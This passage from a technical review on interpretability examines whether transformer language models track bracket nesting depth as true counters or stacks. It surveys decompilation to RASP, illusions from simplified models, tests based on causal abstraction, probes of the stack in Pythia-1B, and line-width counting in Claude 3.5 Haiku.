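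Neither intervention tests a transition, because X measured the output at the position of the replacement, not the state at the next position. The replaced activation also appears to be the output of the last layer, which is not an input to any later position, so changing it could not have affected the next state.

Clustering also works only if the activations fall into separate groups. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, found that a transformer's hidden states separate cleanly for some automata but not for others. A model can encode its state precisely without forming clusters. For example, the two-layer bracket construction puts depths on a quarter circle, where neighbouring depths move closer together as the depth limit rises. A little unrelated variation in the activations could then cause a clustering algorithm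 to merge depths that the next layer still distinguishes.

### Programs decompiled from the weights

Another approach starts from the weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate a transformer into a program and then shorten it. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation selects positions, as attention scores do, another averages a variable over the selected positions, and a third applies a function at each position, as an MLP does. The method has three steps:

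1. Rewrite the network as a program with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the attention heads. This program computes exactly what the network computes, provided that a fixed linear map can replace each layer normalisation.
2. Replace variables and connections with constants wherever this hardly changes the predictions.
3. Replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library where possible, such as "attend to the position just before this one".

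The first step can produce very long programs. It turned a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string into a program of 16,201,616 lines, and a one-layer model for the same task into one of 56 lines. Pruning reduced both programs to the same three lines.

Huang and colleagues trained small models on one task at a time, with no pretraining on text. They trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. A program counts as a success if it matches the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of the inputs. This standard is strict for long strings because, if disagreements were spread evenly over 100 positions, it would require about 99.9% agreement at each one.

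| | Tasks where the best model handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Tasks where none did | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The formal languages include balanced strings of one bracket type. The method succeeded for depth limits of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for 3. The program for depth 4 is the shortest. It averages over all tokens so far, which gives the shares of openers, closers and the single start token, and then applies one function to these three numbers to find the legal next tokens:

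| Text after the start token | Share of openers | Share of closers | Share of the start token | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | opener, end |
| `((` | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | opener, closer |
| `((((` | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | closer |
| `(((())` | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | opener, closer |
| `(((())))` | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | opener, end |

The start token occurs once, so its share is 1 divided by the number of tokens. Dividing the difference between the shares of openers and closers by the start token's share gives the depth, which is 2 in both the second and fourth rows. The function allows an opener if the difference is less than four times the start token's share, and a closer if the difference is above zero, so it does not have to divide. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the average in the sparse Python model lacks this correction for length.

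The programs for depths 2 and 12 are more complicated because the attention gives openers and closers different weights, and the next step has to correct for this. Decompilation failed for the depth-3 model because a linear map could not replace its layer normalisation. The model may have relied on layer normalisation to remove the length, as the construction of Yao and colleagues does, and no fixed linear map could do this. A failed decompilation is therefore not evidence that a model has no simple algorithm, and Huang and colleagues accept that their method may miss some simple algorithms.

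This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce a readable bracket counter. Unlike L*, the method links each line of the program to the network's own operations, and pruning tests by intervention that the deleted parts are unnecessary. However, the task has only one bracket type, so there is no stack to find. The pruning also did not overwrite a depth to see how the next bracket would change it. That test would fail in the depth-4 program, because each position computes its average directly from the tokens without reading the previous position's average.

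The method has not been applied to language models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but that it might contain small programs for particular tasks. They cite induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. These heads occur in language models and match the program the method extracts from a model trained to copy strings.

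### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Any extracted machine raises the question of whether it still matches the network on inputs unlike those used to build it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this for brackets and for code. Their bracket models had two layers with one head each and learned Dyck(20, 10). The second layer found the matching opener by its depth, much as in the hand-written construction. Friedman and colleagues left everything else unchanged and simplified this layer's attention in three ways:

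- **Fewer directions.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions, out of 32, along which these vary most.
- **Clusters.** They replaced every key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- **One-hot attention.** They put all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of openers and closers had occurred in training. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which still closed almost every bracket correctly. On strings that went deeper than the training data, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

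The main directions represent depth only coarsely, along with its parity (whether it is odd or even). Parity is a useful and prominent feature because a matching opener and the position that should attend to it always have the same parity. But it cannot distinguish depth 3 from depth 5, and the simplified heads often attended to an opener whose depth was off by a multiple of two. The simplification had removed the weaker directions that encode finer differences in depth.

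The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar strings is partly confounded with length. The strings with familiar patterns were at most 30 tokens long, much shorter than most training strings, because long patterns almost never repeat. On new strings drawn in the same way as the training data, the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with new patterns. A simplification checked only on short examples can therefore fail even on ordinary data. Length is not the whole explanation, since strings of up to 32 tokens with new patterns also showed a gap.

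One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original everywhere except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the real head sometimes gives the right opener the most weight but spreads too much weight over other positions. Someone who summarised the head as "attends to the matching opener" would therefore overestimate the model's accuracy on deep strings.

Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions with a nesting depth of at most three. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same where the original model was right. Agreement was lower in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Simplifying a head that helps copy names from earlier in the function had the largest effect. When they kept 16 of that head's 64 directions, agreement on repeated words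 was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

Deeper Java functions showed no such gap when results were averaged over all characters, but agreement on closing brackets, which the paper's appendix reports separately, fell with deeper nesting. The gap grew somewhat when the experimenters assigned bracket types at random and added more types. In code that people write, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so a model can predict it even when its bracket matching is damaged. A surrogate's high score on ordinary code may come from these cues.

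These models were small, and the experiments simplified only one head or layer at a time, so the size of the gap in current language models is an open question. Work by Huang and colleagues suggests that the problem persists. Some of their models that failed on long inputs could be decompiled if the program only had to match them at training lengths, but those programs did not match the models on longer inputs. It is also unclear whether the successful programs would match their models beyond the lengths used to fit them, because Huang and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same range, up to 150 tokens. A direct test would be to fit the depth-4 program on strings shorter than 50 tokens and compare it with the model on strings of 100.

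### State tracking in models pretrained on text

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested 12 open pretrained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models with long sequences from hidden Markov models, without further training. The task again involved no brackets. As the context grew, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knows the process and tracks the probability of each hidden state.

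Several methods could produce such predictions, so Dai and colleagues computed the internal quantities each would use and looked for them in Qwen-3-1.7B. They fitted linear probes to the main directions of the residual stream, then patched in activations from another sequence. The patches ranged from the whole vector at one position to the smallest change that makes the probe output the other sequence's value.

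The ideal observer's probabilities were easy to read in the first three layers, but patching those layers had no effect when the task required combining many noisy symbols, even when the patch replaced the whole vector. Later layers probably collect the information again from earlier positions, which the patch left unchanged. Patching later layers did steer the predictions. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly on the task, even a full patch failed, although the probe worked well.

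A prediction based only on the latest symbol was also easy to read in all cases. Patching it changed the output when the latest symbol nearly determined the hidden state, but had essentially no effect when the model needed a longer history. A weighted combination of the last few symbols, with weights the model estimates from the prompt, had the strongest effect across both situations. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the ideal observer with a limited window of recent symbols instead of updating a state from symbol to symbol.

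The same is unlikely to hold for brackets. In a typical hidden Markov model, old symbols gradually lose their relevance, so a model with a short window can predict almost as well as one with a long window. An unclosed bracket stays relevant however far back it is, so a model with a short window would fail on long-distance matches. The patches also tested only the next prediction, not whether a changed state leads to the right following state once another symbol arrives.

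*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a different kind of automaton. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of a one-layer language model into readable features, some of which form loops. In a name such as `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`, one feature is active on the capitalised words and makes an underscore more likely, while another is active on the underscore and makes a capitalised word more likely. These features act as states, and the model moves between them through the tokens it writes, so replacing the last token is enough to change the state. Nesting depth can't be tracked this way because the last token alone does not determine it.

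## Whether the bracket mechanisms can be written as counters or stacks

A network can represent the correct nesting depth at every token without being a counter. A counter computes each depth from the previous one, while a transformer can compute each depth directly from all the text so far. Both can produce the same depths, so distinguishing them requires changing the state at one token and checking the depth at the next.

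### A test in five steps

Let h_t be the activations that the experimenter treats as the state after token x_t. A full test of a proposed machine then has these steps:

1. Fit a map φ from activations to machine states, so that φ(h_t) is, for example, a depth of 2 or the stack `( [`.
2. Write down a transition rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next token.
3. On new strings, check that the states follow the rule: φ(h_(t+1)) = δ(φ(h_t), x_(t+1)).
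4. On the same strings, check that the network gives high probability to the tokens that the machine allows next.
5. Replace the state in h_t with a state s′ from another prefix. Check that the next state becomes δ(s′, x_(t+1)) and that the predictions change to match.

The third step adds information only where the map's reading differs from the true depth. If the map always reads the true depth, the states obey the counter's rule automatically, because the depth of any string goes up by one at an opener and down by one at a closer. Suppose the map reads 4 where the true depth is 3, and the next token is an opener. A counter at 4 would move to 5, but a network that recomputes the depth from scratch may well get the correct value, 4.

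The fifth step applies an idea called causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a common theory for the methods of mechanistic interpretability. A small machine is an abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's activations into the machine's variables in such a way that

translation of (network after an edit) = machine after (translation of the edit)

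Editing the network and then translating the result into the counter or stack must give the same answer as translating the edit first and then making it in the counter or stack. The translation combines three simplifications. For a counter, it would ignore every activation that doesn't encode depth, treat the rest as a single variable, and treat all values that encode the same depth, such as 2, as one value.

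In practice, a network can match a machine such as a counter or stack to varying degrees. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input, replaces some of its activations with those from a source input, and makes the corresponding replacement in the machine. The accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the machine give the same output.

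This score depends heavily on the choice of replacements. Geiger and colleagues note that it reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. With four equally common bracket types, two unrelated stacks have the same type on top in a quarter of cases. A network that closed brackets perfectly but did not respond to any replacement would still score about 25% on the next closer. It is safer to count only replacements that change the machine's answer, and to score the next state as well as the output.

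Some proposed states fail at the first step because no suitable map exists. For example, the same average in the sparse Python model can correspond to a depth of 1 in a short text and a depth of 2 in a longer one, so the map would also need the length of the text. Geiger and colleagues point out that an abstraction fails when two inputs produce the same activation with different meanings.

Finding the right map can also require a search. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike (both matching or both mismatched). It was not apparent from the trained network's weights whether it compares the shapes within each pair first, but a learned rotation of its hidden activations aligned them with an algorithm that does. Because the proposed algorithm guides such a search, experimenters should run the same search on an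 untrained network, as X did with clusters of activations.

X also describes what a transition test would require for a process with random transitions. From one of the four hidden states, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and moves to two other states with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. After an experimenter forces the network into that state, the network's prediction one position later should mix the symbols of those three states in the same proportions. The experiment in X did not test for this mixture.

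### What an edit at one token changes at the next

The fifth step runs into a difficulty that recurrent networks do not have. For example, when the hand-written two-layer transformer of Yao and colleagues reads the three tokens `( [ ]` (not counting its start token), its first layer computes the depths 1, 2 and 1. At `]`, the second layer attends to the latest opener with a depth of 1, which is `(`, and allows `)`.

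Now an experimenter overwrites the depth stored at `[`, between the two layers. The table compares the result with what a counter would do.

| | Depth at `(` | Depth at `[` | Depth at `]` | Closer allowed after `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 2 | 1 | `)` |
| Counter, depth at `[` set to 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | some closer |
| Transformer, same edit | 1 | 5 | 1 | `)` |
| Counter, depth at `[` set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
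| Transformer, same edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | `]` |

The transformer's depth at `]` stays at 1 in both cases, because its first layer has already computed it from the three tokens. Setting the depth at `[` to 5 doesn't change the prediction, since `(` is still the latest opener at depth 1. Setting the depth at `[` to 1 makes the second layer find `[` and allow `]`, whereas a counter would have reached zero and allowed no closer.

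This network closes every bracket correctly but fails the fifth step both times. Failing a one-token edit is therefore weak evidence that a transformer lacks a depth variable. Experimenters can adapt the test in three ways.

A later position receives information about earlier ones only through their keys and values. If an experimenter replaces all of these, at every layer, with those from another prefix of the same length, the network continues exactly as if it had processed the other prefix. Any machine that predicts the network's behaviour therefore passes this test, so the replacement adds nothing to the fourth step.

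A partial replacement is more informative. In Pythia-1B, one could replace only the activations' components along the 24 stack directions, at every position, with those from another string. If the model then predicted the closing bracket that fits the other string's stack, this would be stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after deletion, because damage alone would rarely produce that particular prediction. A failure would be harder to interpret, because later components could rebuild the old stack from the original tokens, which are still in the input.

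Experimenters can also treat layers, instead of tokens, as the steps of the machine. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes such an algorithm for composing permutations, in which each layer combines the results for neighbouring blocks of tokens. The blocks double in length with each layer, so the stretch of text an experimenter has to patch to change the answer also grows exponentially with network depth. Before the last step, a position stores how its block would change any starting state, rather than the state itself.

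The same scheme works for brackets. For one bracket type, a block needs only two numbers: a, its closers without a partner inside the block, and b, its openers without one. Two neighbouring blocks combine as

(a₁, b₁) · (a₂, b₂) = (a₁ + a₂ − m, b₁ + b₂ − m), where m = min(b₁, a₂)

With several bracket types, the result for each block is its unmatched brackets. In `( [ ]`, the block `[ ]` has none, so combining it with `(` gives `(`. If an experimenter replaced the result for `[ ]` with the result for `[ {`, the next layer should produce `( [ {`. Here the edit carries forward because the next layer reads the edited result instead of the raw tokens.

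Combining blocks in pairs would take six doublings to cover a string of 48 brackets, the longest in several of the Pythia-1B tests. The model's 16 layers are enough for that, but the part of the circuit that Ji and colleagues assign to encoding tokens and updating the stack has attention heads only in layers 0, 1 and 2. Three doublings would cover only eight tokens, so Pythia-1B probably doesn't combine blocks strictly in pairs. A head can average over many tokens at once, and other heads may also contribute.

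The last option is to settle for a machine that describes only behaviour. Geiger and colleagues show that any behaviour fits a causal model with two variables, an input and the output it causes, so this kind of description is a weak claim. Such a machine can still help predict errors but, like an automaton extracted with L*, it can't establish that a network uses a stack.

If the network recomputes depth at every token, it makes more sense to split the fifth step into two experiments. The first changes the depth computed at one token and checks whether later layers at that token use the new value. The second changes what a single bracket contributes and checks the depth at later tokens. For instance, setting one opener's contribution to zero should lower every later depth by one. A network that passes both tests computes the same quantity as a counter and uses it in the same way, but it does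 not carry the count from token to token.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

There is good evidence that a production model does this kind of counting, though for line width instead of brackets. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. To do this, it has to track the number of characters since the last newline, although tokens aren't labeled with their length.

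A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in this count, but the model does not store the count along a single direction. The average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors for large counts very large. It also lets the model compare counts by rotating one curve onto another, much as the hand-written bracket transformer places counts on a quarter circle to find equal ones.

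Attention heads make the comparison by attending to the previous newline, where the model stores the line's width. Each head rotates the curves so that attention is strongest when the current count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs encodes how many characters remain. The model then combines that number with the length of the predicted next word.

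The model estimates the number of characters in the line. A counting head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output depends on how much attention still goes to the newline, which indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies this number by about four, the average token length in characters, and then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter. Different heads shift their attention at different points in the line, so together they give a finer estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

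Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the count. Deleting the count's subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. In a more precise experiment, they took a 42-character line and replaced the average activation for its count with the average for another count. Editing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

They made this replacement at three neighbouring layers and at both of the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count 6 characters lower so that the two counts agreed. Editing both makes sense if the network keeps a separate estimate at each position. But this does not test a transition from one count to the next, because they measured the effect on the line break, not on the count at a following token. By their account of the heads, editing only the earlier token's count should barely change the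 next one, since the first-layer heads read the tokens themselves. Second-layer heads also use the first estimate, so a small part of the edit might carry over.

The study makes it more plausible that large models also have a usable variable for nesting depth, and it suggests how to look for one. Models may represent depth along a curve, in which case deleting the single direction found by regression would remove only part of the representation. The team made little progress at first with probes and patching, partly because they were probing for mixtures of quantities that the model stores separately. They found the right variables by first breaking the activations into sparse features.

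There are also important differences between the tasks:

- A probe for the character count is typically off by about five. Such an error often does no harm to a line break, but a depth that is off by one gives the wrong number of brackets.
- The character count only goes up until a newline resets it. Nesting depth also goes down, and no single token always resets it to zero.
- Depth has far fewer values than 150, so a curve could keep them further apart.

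The features for the character count cover wider ranges at higher counts. If a depth code had the same property, the deepest levels would be the hardest to distinguish. CodeLlama's failures at nine to eleven openers fit this explanation, but they also fit several others.

Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 different pairs of characters into the prompt. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, including `@@`, `}}` and `>>`, greatly reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79. Many of these pairs drew the counting heads' attention away from the newline. In a code diff, `@@` marks a place where a line may begin, so the model may be applying a rule that is useful there.

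### How close each case comes to a counter or stack

The table shows how the test applies to the main cases. The small model for one bracket type, which Huang and colleagues turned into a readable program, serves as a control.

| Case | Proposed state | Transition rule | Difference from a true counter or stack | Tests reported | Further tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for Dyck(1, 4) | Depth, from the shares of openers, closers and the start token | Add or subtract one | Averages all tokens afresh each time | Outputs; pruning | Change one bracket's contribution |
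| CodeLlama-7b, head L30H0 | Number of closers due | None proposed | Covers only the end of a line and one bracket type | Outputs; scaling and patching heads | Next state; exchange of the stored depth |
| Sparse Python model | Share of `[` among the tokens | Each token updates the average | Depends on length; no described subtraction for `]` | Outputs; predicted failures; patching nodes | Next state; exchange of the channel's value |
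| Pythia-1B | Type of bracket in each stack slot | Push or pop | Rebuilds the stack at each token; readings often wrong | Reading slots; deleting stack directions | Next state; exchange of stacks |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, line width | Characters since the last newline | Add the token's length; reset at a newline | Estimates the count afresh and never counts down | Reading, deleting and replacing the count | Effect of a replacement on the next count |

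The line-width study comes closest to passing, because replacing the count changed the behaviour as expected for a counter. The Pythia-1B results concern the richest state, but deleting the stack directions shows only that the model depends on something in them, not that replacing one stack with another would make the model produce the new stack's closing bracket.

The probe results for Pythia-1B also limit how good a stack anyone can read from it with the same tools. The probe that Ji and colleagues trained for slot 4 was right 50.0% of the time. A reading of all four slots is right only if the fourth is right, so at positions where slot 4 exists,

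P(all four slots right) ≤ P(slot 4 right) ≈ 0.50

A four-slot stack read by these probes is therefore entirely correct at no more than about half of those positions. The actual share is probably much lower, so a machine that started from these readings would usually start with the wrong stack. If the other three probes were as accurate at those positions as they are overall, and all four made mistakes independently, the share would be 0.794 × 0.606 × 0.569 × 0.500, or about 14%, compared with 0.4% for guessing.

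This bound applies to the probes, not to the network. The probes are linear and read a single layer, so other probes might do better. The network also doesn't need the whole stack at one position, because the top bracket is enough to choose the next closer. It ranks the correct closer first among the four at 86% of positions.

The third step could use these same probes without new interventions. A researcher would read the stack at one token, push or pop according to that token, and compare the result with the reading at the next token.

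### Noise or a different computation

Despite these differences, one can still argue that a small machine is the right summary. Pushing and popping four bracket types takes eight rules, whereas the circuit in Pythia-1B has 26 components. Every physical device makes some errors when carrying out an algorithm, and people still describe a calculator with a weak battery as adding. Many apparent errors are also unrelated to tracking. Most of Pythia-1B's wrong predictions are openers, which were usually legal, and a model with an exact count could still predict `)))` instead of `))))` because the longer token is rare. On this view, a counter or stack describes what the network is computing, and the errors come from imprecise activations, competing predictions and imperfect probes.

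Geiger and colleagues give this position some support by treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They say that the right measure depends on the purpose, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful description on some inputs but not on others. A stack description that is accurate on nearly all ordinary code could be good enough for predicting syntax errors, even if it is wrong about how the network avoids them.

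The opposing view is that the errors are too regular to be noise. The sparse Python model fails on long nested lists and on flat lists below a comment with an extra opener, and Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the average. Even a counter with random errors would not be expected to fail on long lists, because extra elements add no brackets to count. The second failure is less informative, since a counter that did not recognise comments would also end one too high and choose `]]`. The failure on long lists makes the average the better description of that model, even though a counter gives the same answer on most lists. The line-width study also supports this view, since inserting `@@` in a line disrupts the model's prediction by far more than two extra characters should.

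For any other model, the test is whether a second description of the mechanism predicts which inputs fail. A noisy counter should fail more often as the number of brackets grows, regardless of how many ordinary words are between them. An average should become less accurate as added words dilute it. A lookup should fail mainly when several opening brackets resemble the correct one. The test strings for Pythia-1B are almost all brackets, so they can't separate the effect of bracket count from that of text length.

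How long errors last would also help test whether Pythia-1B carries a stack forward. The bottom bracket of a stack stays the same until it closes, and the probe for that slot is wrong about 21% of the time. If the model carried a stack and had stored the wrong type at the bottom, the reading should stay wrong until that bracket closed. If the model instead recomputed the type at each token, with independent errors, a wrong reading would be followed by another only about 21% of the time. Long-lasting errors would not prove that the model carries a stack, because rereading the same tokens can repeat the same mistake. Errors that disappear at the next token would be evidence against a carried stack if they come from the network and not from the probe.
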